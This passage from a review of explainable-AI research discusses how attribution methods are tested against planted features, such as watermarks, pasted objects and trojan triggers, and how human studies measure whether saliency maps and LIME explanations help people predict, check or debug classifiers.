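No complete ranking of attribution methods has held across these measures. VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad were far ahead in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, but Klein and colleagues found that neither VarGrad nor SmoothGrad made maps substantially more faithful. Samek and colleagues ranked LRP first. In Tomsett and colleagues' network, which had no biases, gradient × input is the same as LRP with the ε-rule, and it ranked first or last depending on which pixels were removed first. Klein and colleagues compared 18 earlier evaluations and found contradictory conclusions about Grad-CAM.

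Expected Gradients seems to have the most stable ranking, because it ranked first in LATEC and the measures mostly agreed about it. None of the earlier evaluations that Klein and colleagues reviewed had included it, so other studies need to confirm this result. At least six of LATEC's eleven faithfulness measures work by removing or restoring parts of the input, so they could share a bias, as the complexity measures seem to.

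A narrower comparison is easier to defend. To find out which features a particular model depends on, someone can remove the highest-ranked features from that model's inputs, using replacements that make sense for the data, and compare the effect with that of random removals of the same size and shape. The result would apply to that model and that question, and would be a poor reason to prefer the same attribution method for another model or question.

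## What happens when the right answer is known in advance?

Nobody knows exactly which features an ordinary network uses, so researchers have tried making a network use a feature they chose. They plant the feature in the training data, confirm that the trained network relies on it, and check whether an attribution method finds it. Olden and colleagues knew which variables mattered in their simulated data, but not which ones the networks trained on that data used. Localisation tests have the same limitation, because they use the object's known location in the photograph, and the network may rely on something else.

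Researchers can easily make mistakes when checking that the network relies on the feature. In a 2020 test, Adebayo and others trained a classifier to tell dogs from birds, using pictures in which each animal always appeared against its own kind of background. The classifier did well with the background alone, so they assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it also did well with the animal alone. A correct map could therefore have highlighted either.

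### Dogs pasted into bamboo forests

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, made 100,000 composite pictures for a benchmark called BAM. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, and measured the accuracy of each with parts of the picture missing:

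| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Without the object, the first network could only guess, and would be right 10% of the time. The second network doesn't need the object at all. A good attribution method should therefore give a dog's pixels much more credit in the first network than in the second. Of the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference, while guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both networks.

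Yang and Kim also varied how much a network relied on dogs. They trained ten scene networks, with dogs in one category of scene for the first network, in two for the second, and so on. Removing the dogs cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when dogs appeared only in that category, but only from 95% to 93% when they appeared in every category. Grad-CAM's attributions for the dog closely followed this decline in reliance, while those of the other saliency methods changed far less. This is good evidence for Grad-CAM, because its maps tracked how much the network relied on the dog and not just where the dog was.

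In another test, Yang and Kim altered a patch that looked like a dog until adding it to a picture hardly changed the network's output. Most methods still gave that area much more credit in over 80% of the pictures; the exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. However, Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions. If some pixels in the patch add 3 to the score and others subtract 3, a method that reports both correctly will still appear to highlight the dog once the negative values are removed.

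### Questions about coloured shapes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used computer-generated pictures of three to ten solid shapes on a grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, with about 40,000 questions that concern a single shape and 100,000 that are more complex. Because the relevant shape depends on the question, a method cannot score well by outlining everything in the picture.

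The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For these correct answers, Arras and colleagues measured the share of each map's total attribution that fell on the relevant shape, and the share that fell on any shape:

| Method | On the relevant shape | On any shape |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
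| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Both methods assign almost all credit to shapes, so LRP outscores integrated gradients only because it assigns less to the irrelevant ones. But those shapes may deserve some credit. The network may need to rule them out to find the tiny cyan sphere, and a faithful map would then include them. Arras and colleagues repeated the test using only questions about colour, which can be read only from the shape itself, and the best methods' scores barely changed. This supports their assumption that the network needs the relevant shape, but does not show that it ignores the others.

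The table also shows each method at its best, because Arras and colleagues tried many settings and kept those that scored highest against the known answers. With other settings, integrated gradients scored only 0.27 (using a black reference image), and LRP did very poorly (using the ε-rule in every layer). Someone explaining an ordinary network has no known answers to help them choose settings, so they could easily get much worse maps. Samek had helped to invent LRP, though the images and code are public.

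Grad-CAM was among the best methods in BAM and the worst in CLEVR-XAI. Resolution probably explains part of this, because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, and many of CLEVR-XAI's shapes are tiny, while BAM's objects were a third to a half the size of the scene. Arras and colleagues also took as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the relevant shape contained and measured the share that lay on it. Grad-CAM's share was 17% overall but 55% for shapes larger than 1,000 pixels, the same as the plain gradient's. The two benchmarks also measure different things. BAM checks whether a region's attribution changes when its importance changes, which a blurry map can do well, whereas CLEVR-XAI requires the attribution to fall inside an outline.

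Guided backpropagation's result seems to contradict the randomisation tests. About four fifths of the attribution it placed on shapes fell on the relevant one, which would be impossible if it simply reproduced the picture. Arras and colleagues conclude that the randomisation tests are too far removed from the prediction. But they point out that an ordinary image classifier processes a picture in much the same way whichever class the user asks about, while in their network the question changes the internal layers. Guided backpropagation could therefore show which shape a question concerns and still explain poorly why a classifier labels a picture "panda" rather than "busby".

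### Labels decided by a coin toss

Zhou and colleagues found a way to guarantee that a network uses the planted feature. Suppose the task is to distinguish two similar species of bird:

1. Keep each photograph's label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other species. A network that looks only at the original photograph now has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% if r = 0.5.
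2. Add a watermark to every photograph that now has the first label.
3. Train a network on the altered photographs. If it reaches 95% accuracy on new ones, it must be using the watermark.
4. Measure how much of the attribution falls where a watermark is or could have been. It should be close to 100%.

The last step includes places without a watermark because its absence is also evidence. A map that highlights an empty corner may be correct.

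Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way with r = 0.5, using watermarks, blurring, noise and changes of brightness or hue. They then applied the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution in the right regions. A random map would have scored about 40%, because those regions covered 40% of the picture on average. Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, took part in the study, so the poor results are hard to dismiss as the work of a rival group.

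The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. SHAP also worked better when the watermark was easier to see. This limits SHAP's value for finding accidental artefacts, because people are most likely to need help with the ones that are hard to see.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which some researchers had used as attributions for text. A network with attention averages its representations of the words, and the weights determine how much each position counts. Zhou's team gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used these articles. They made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

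The network may not have needed to attend to the articles directly. Before the attention step, another part of the network passes information along the sentence in both directions, so a neighbouring word's representation could record whether the article was "a" or "the". The attention weights may describe the attention step correctly, but they mislead a reader who takes them to show which words mattered.

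Rationale models did better. One part of such a model selects a few words, and another classifies the review from those words alone. In the same test, all but one of the trained models selected articles almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues then made the articles match the label in only one half of each review and used a randomly chosen article throughout the other half. The models sometimes selected the random articles too, especially when trained by reinforcement learning. A reader would wrongly assume that these words had affected the prediction.

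### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults called trojans in an image classifier. A trojan makes a network give a particular wrong output when a trigger appears. For example, they pasted a smiley face into a few training pictures and labelled them "bullfrog". Adding the smiley face to new pictures then made the network classify them as bullfrogs 95.8% of the time. They used 12 triggers, including patches such as the smiley face, artistic styles that affected the whole picture, and ordinary objects such as forks.

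Casper and colleagues used the patches to test 16 attribution methods on two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They gave each method a picture that already contained the patch and compared its map with the patch's outline. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector. Only occlusion consistently beat a blank map, which highlights nothing.

If the score penalises every highlight outside the patch, a blank map is hard to beat, because a patch covered only 8% of the picture. Still, an explanation that scores worse than a blank map is of little use for finding a patch. Occlusion had an advantage here because all the evidence for "bullfrog" was in one smiley face, so covering it should have sharply lowered the model's score for "bullfrog".

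The test was also easier than a real search, since someone looking for an unknown trigger would not already have pictures that contained it. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. But they caution that their benchmark offers only one perspective, and that it isn't clear how strongly failing it counts against a method.

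### A feature that only cancels noise

Planted features can also reveal disagreement about what the right answer is. Suppose a microphone in a concert hall records a singer and some traffic, while a microphone in the street records only the traffic. If the singer's level is s and the traffic's is d, the readings are

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

A linear model can recover the singer's level exactly as x₁ − x₂. With s = 5 and d = 3, it computes 8 − 3 = 5. The street microphone gets a weight of −1, equal in size to the other weight, although its reading is unrelated to the singer. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses these equations as its basic example and notes that suppressors also affect common explanation methods. The 12 unrelated features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data gained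 weight in the same way.

SHAP also credits the street microphone. Suppose the singer is at her average level and the traffic is 2 units above its average. If SHAP fills in unknown readings ignoring the known ones, it gives the hall microphone 2 and the street microphone −2. If it fills them in conditional on the known ones, and the two levels are normally distributed and equally variable, the values shrink to 0.5 and −0.5.

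*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a blood marker that indicates a disease but has different normal levels in men and women. The disease is equally common in both sexes. A model that adjusts for sex will diagnose more accurately, but a doctor who sees that the model relies on sex may wrongly conclude that one sex is more likely to have the disease.

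Wilming and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. Each picture's class affected pixels in the two left corners. A shared disturbance, unrelated to the class, affected the two upper corners, so a linear classifier could use the upper right corner to cancel the disturbance in the upper left. With the strongest signal they tried, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate.

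They scored each method by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pixel related to the class ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. Guessing gives 0.5. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, and SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Four methods that take account of how the pixels vary together came close to 1. The simplest of these multiplies the model's weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which gives each feature's covariance with the model's output. If the singer and the traffic each have a variance of 1, the microphones get

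(2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0).

Wilming and colleagues conclude that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relation to what is being predicted. They object to the LIME paper's suggestion that a doctor could use highlighted symptoms to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, because some of those symptoms might be suppressors.

The obvious reply is that the model does use the suppressor. If the street microphone fails and reads 0, the model's answer changes from 5 to 8, so a faithful attribution must include the microphone. Wilming and colleagues distinguish this meaning of importance from their own. Their preferred methods can be unfaithful to the model. For example, the bank's model uses income and ignores postcode, but these methods would still credit postcode because it is correlated with income.

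The dispute is therefore over what an attribution should mean. A doctor studying a disease needs to know which features are related to it, but an engineer predicting the effect of a broken sensor needs to know which features the model uses. The low scores in this test show that a faithful attribution can mislead someone who reads it as a fact about the world, but they are not evidence that the attributions are unfaithful.

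### A test inside a language model

A newer test applies attribution methods to a language model's internal features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity in one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into 32,768 features. They trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, then explained the classifiers' outputs with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input.

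To know the right answers in advance, they made 100 pairs of sentences. In some pairs they deleted the only emotional word, and in others they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence. They then measured how well the attributions picked out the internal features whose activity had changed. The AUROC was 0.792 for additions but 0.520, close to chance, for deletions. As with Zhou and colleagues' watermarks, the methods detected something present better than something missing.

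A change in a feature's activity does not prove that the feature affected the output, so these known answers are weaker than a planted watermark. Xie and Al-Moubayed did check whether the edits moved GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" in the expected direction, and 77% of deletions and 70% of additions did.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also changed individual features and measured the effect on GPT-2. The attribution methods agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but agreed much less with these measured effects. For SHAP and integrated gradients on the more flexible classifier, the correlation with the size of the effect was about 0.28. The comparison may be unfair to the attribution methods, because they explained the small classifier while the measured effects were on GPT-2's own output, and a feature can matter to one and not the other. The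 result is still a reason not to treat agreement between methods as evidence that they are right.

### Are planted features too simple?

A watermark is usually one feature in one place and may predict the label perfectly. Real networks combine many weaker, overlapping cues, so a method that finds watermarks might miss what matters in an ordinary photograph. Yang and Kim accept that success on their benchmark does not guarantee success on real pictures, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too.

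Their answer is convincing only if the planted test is easier than the real task in every way that matters to the method. CLEVR-XAI's small shapes are harder for Grad-CAM than a greyhound that fills half a photograph, so its failure on the shapes is weak evidence that it would fail on the greyhound. A slight change of hue may also be harder to show in a heatmap than an object, even when the network relies entirely on the hue.

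The best method also changed with the planted feature. Grad-CAM did well with large pasted objects, LRP and integrated gradients with small shapes on a plain background, SHAP with visible watermarks, and occlusion with patches. A benchmark result is therefore most useful to someone whose problem resembles the benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run for this reason. Suppose a hospital fears that its cancer classifier relies on a timestamp in the corner of some X-rays. Its engineers could first train a similar classifier on randomly relabelled X-rays, with timestamps on only the positive ones, so that it has to use the timestamp. If the real classifier's map does not highlight the timestamp, that is some evidence that the classifier ignores it, but only if the same explanation method highlighted the timestamp in the trial. Even then, the method might miss a fainter mark that the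 engineers did not test.

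## Did the explanations help people?

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be useless to the person reading it. The inventors of LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP had tested their explanations on people, but mostly in small studies they designed themselves. From 2020, other researchers ran controlled studies in which people used explanations to predict a model's outputs, check its answers or find its faults. The explanations helped with some of these tasks, made no difference to others, and occasionally made people do worse.

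### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this ability in 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The study used two models, one that predicted whether sentences from film reviews were positive and one that predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

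In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the same outputs again. In the other test, they saw an input and the model's prediction, and predicted its output for an altered version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so the students could not succeed just by working out the right answer.

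LIME raised accuracy on the table data from about 71% by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points), but on the film reviews it added only 1 point. None of the other four kinds of explanation, which included if-then rules and similar known cases, clearly helped on either dataset, though similar cases did raise accuracy by 9.5 points when the students had to judge altered inputs.

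Every group saw explanations before retaking the test, so some of LIME's gain could have come from practice. But practice should also have helped the students who saw other explanations of the table data, and they gained only about 3 points on average. Chance is a bigger worry, because Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons of this kind. Even if no explanation worked, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one result as strong as LIME's.

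One example from the study suggests why LIME helped people so little with text. A review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model judged the review positive. Replacing three words, with "teary" and "devoid" among the new ones, changed the prediction to negative. LIME had given all three original words tiny weights, so a reader would have expected no change. LIME estimates the effect of removing words, which is a poor guide to the effect of replacing them.

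Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger study of image classifiers. They collected answers from 1,150 crowd workers and analysed the 723 who passed their checks. Each worker saw only one kind of explanation, which removes the problem of practice. Workers studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, predicted its output for seven new pictures without any explanations, and did this three times. There were three tasks:

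- One classifier, modelled on the one in the LIME study, told huskies from wolves by the background.
- Another distinguished the leaves of two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape.
- The third was an ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

One group saw the kind of map vision scientists use, which marks the conspicuous parts of a picture and doesn't depend on the classifier. The table gives each group's average accuracy over the three rounds.

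| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad produced statistically significant gains on huskies and wolves, as did the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on leaves. None of the maps helped with the foxes. Maps that didn't depend on the classifier helped little or not at all, so the gains can't have come from workers simply paying more attention when they had a map.

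### Checking a classifier's answers

People who use a classifier often have to decide whether to accept its label for a picture. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 online participants this task in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Everyone saw a picture, the classifier's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label. About half the participants judged labels for ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged dog-breed labels.

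| Shown as well as the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small part of a picture that keeps the class score highest. Nguyen and colleagues also tried the gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

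On ImageNet, showing people similar pictures helped significantly more than Grad-CAM, which was no better than a map of the most prominent object made without using the classifier. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with similar pictures or extremal perturbation maps. These averages include many hard cases, because a third of the pictures had been altered slightly to fool the classifier. On the altered dog pictures, all the explanations tended to make people agree with the wrong label.

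The heatmaps look better on an ordinary mix of ImageNet photographs, where people were right 84.8% of the time with the confidence score alone and about 2 to 4 percentage points more often with a heatmap. The map that didn't use the classifier also gave a gain in that range, so the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the prediction.

Nguyen and colleagues observe that a heatmap often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Similar pictures from the training data can give people a reason to reject a wrong label. For example, when the classifier labelled a photograph of a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the training pictures showed the lorikeet's blue and orange pattern, which the bee-eater lacked. The same approach can fail for dog breeds, because an untrained person may see no difference between two breeds even with pictures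 of both.

They repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who had Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, and the six who had similar pictures were right 77% of the time. This is weak evidence, because even if all 330 answers were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

Attributions have done better outside image classification. Nguyen and colleagues list studies in which attributions helped people classify film reviews, detect fake reviews, and predict from medical records which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. However, Bansal and colleagues found that people in their text study did better because explanations made them accept the model's answers more often, whether right or wrong. If a model is more accurate than its user, agreeing with it more often will raise the user's accuracy even if the user has learned nothing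 from the explanation.

### Finding a faulty model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale.

With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a classifier that worked properly and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. People rejected other faulty classifiers more firmly. One of these had been trained on some wrong labels, and people rejected it mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The maps could hardly have helped them, because maps of the same picture looked much alike whether the model had been trained with the right label for it or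 the wrong one.

The paper concludes that people failed to identify faulty models from the maps. This seems too harsh for the classifier that relied on the background, because a fall from 4 to 2 is large and most participants said that its maps did not highlight the part they expected. Still, some of them recommended the classifier, and the study had no comparison group without maps.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included such a group in a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They recruited 200 people and warned only some of them that a classifier might rely on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label but has no real connection with it. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw only the faulty classifier's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, and those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating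 of 3. The medians were the same among people who were warned, but in that group the difference was not statistically significant. The median fell to 2 only among people who were warned and also saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has named, such as stripes.

The paper concludes that no explanation was effective when people didn't know about the cue. That is fair if "effective" means making people reject the model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer who has moved from approval to doubt might investigate further.

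The same paper also tested the maps without participants. The researchers added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of one age group, so that a model trained on them would use the tag to predict age. They then used SSIM, a similarity score on which 1 means identical, to compare the maps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Maps from four gradient methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model, but they also scored 0.46 to 0.61 for a sound model that ignored the tag. Someone who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't be sure that the model relies on it.

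The maps also gave little warning when an X-ray had no tag. A map cannot highlight a tag that isn't there, so this is hardly a failure of the methods. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue to choose pictures that contain it. Even this didn't work well when the cue was a blurred background.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task, but a good score would not show whether a person would notice the cue. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current tests may not apply to real debugging, and suggests building a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models.

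### Did ratings, performance and automatic measures agree?

Researchers could avoid many of these studies if people's opinions of an explanation, or a score computed without people, predicted how much it would help. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared these three measures in a study with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME for 12 ImageNet categories. For each category, they estimated the classifier's accuracy and predicted which of six more pictures it would classify correctly.

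| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automatic measures on which it did best, out of 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The three kinds of evidence gave different results. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People performed best with Grad-CAM, although its lead over guided backpropagation in predictions about single pictures was not significant. Guided backpropagation did best on the automatic measures, including a deletion test.

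Grad-CAM's lead was small and may have come partly from the way the maps were drawn. Every group could see the original picture above the map, but the researchers laid Grad-CAM's colours over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation's map had none behind it. Every group also saw maps of some kind, so the study can't show whether any of the three methods helped. An error rate of 37% is lower than the 50% expected from guessing, but it isn't necessarily good, because someone who expected every picture to be classified correctly would be wrong only as often as the classifier.

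Kares and colleagues also checked whether participants estimated accuracy better for categories whose maps scored well. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, they did better when more of the map fell on the marked object. On several other measures, they did better for categories whose maps scored worse. For example, their estimates were better when maps changed more after a small change to the picture, which most researchers would count as a fault. These links are fragile because, with 12 categories, each measure had only 12 values per method, so a category that was easy to judge for some unrelated reason could create or hide a link.

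Earlier studies had found much the same disagreement. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and found no evidence that the students predicted the model's output better after explanations they had rated highly. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22, and mostly close to zero, between three localisation measures and people's accuracy. Colin and colleagues found that some of the methods that did best on a deletion test were among the least useful to the workers in their study. These results do not show that faithfulness is unimportant, because the deletion test is an unreliable measure of it. But a high score on one of these measures is a poor substitute for testing the explanation on people.

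### Why some tasks suited the maps

Colin and colleagues looked for a reason why maps helped with huskies and leaves but not with foxes. The one difference they found was that the areas highlighted in the fox maps looked much the same for both species, according to a program that approximates human judgements of similarity. The fox maps were not noticeably less faithful, based on the deletion test, or more complex, based on how well a computer could compress them.

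A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map highlights snow, a person can guess the rule immediately. If it highlights a fox's ears, the classifier might be responding to their length, their shape or the colour of their tips. The map for the other species will highlight the ears too.

This account is plausible, but it rests on three tasks that differ in other ways. In particular, the researchers had deliberately trained the husky classifier to follow a simple rule, relying on the background. The fox classifier was an ordinary ImageNet network and may not have followed any rule that people could learn from 15 pictures, whatever explanations they were shown.

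The other studies fit a similar pattern. LIME helped most with tabular data, where people can learn a good deal about what the model uses from a column's name and the sign of its weight. Saliency maps raised some suspicion of a classifier that relied on the background, because people could see that the highlights were in the wrong place. The maps were little help in judging whether a predicted dog breed was right, because the evidence for and against it is on the same dog. Explanations therefore seem to help when a model follows a simple rule and the location of the evidence reveals that rule. Testing this would require varying the two conditions separately, which no study has done.

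### Could an engineer learn as much from test examples?

A more basic argument against attribution as an engineering tool would apply even if every map were faithful. An attribution shows which features of one input influenced the output, so it doesn't help much in predicting what the model will do with very different inputs. For familiar inputs, an engineer could instead run the model on a set of test examples and see which features go with which answers. For example, anyone who sorted the husky classifier's test images by its answers would probably notice that snow went with one of them.

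The strongest exception is a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues, which used attributions to show people which words influenced a text classifier. This helped people alter examples until the classifier failed, and find failures that were not already in the test set. But the work took a great deal of human effort, explored only texts close to existing ones, and would be hard to scale up.

Colin and colleagues' results are evidence against the argument in its general form. All the workers saw the same husky and wolf pictures with the same predictions. Those without maps were right 62% of the time, and those with Grad-CAM maps were right 82% of the time. These workers learned more from 15 examples with maps than from 15 without, though an engineer with thousands of examples might not need the maps. Nguyen and colleagues' results are more favourable to the argument, since similar pictures worked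 better than Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but their participants were checking single answers rather than looking for a general fault.

Test examples also can't show which feature a classifier uses when two features always occur together. If every wolf in the test images stands in snow, an engineer can't tell from the classifier's answers alone whether it uses the wolf or the snow. A faithful saliency map could show which. Covering the snow and running the classifier again could too, but that is occlusion, which is itself an attribution method.

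Maps have also helped people find faults in practice, as with Grad-CAM and the classifier of doctors and nurses. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) as another case where explanations exposed a spurious cue. These cases show that a map can lead someone to a real fault, but not how often this happens or whether the same people would have found the fault without it.

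Most of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed said explanations had helped them. These reports are weaker evidence than a measured improvement in their work, because the students in Hase and Bansal's tests could not tell which explanations were helping them. The practitioners may well be right, though, particularly if they worked with tabular data, where LIME did best in those tests.
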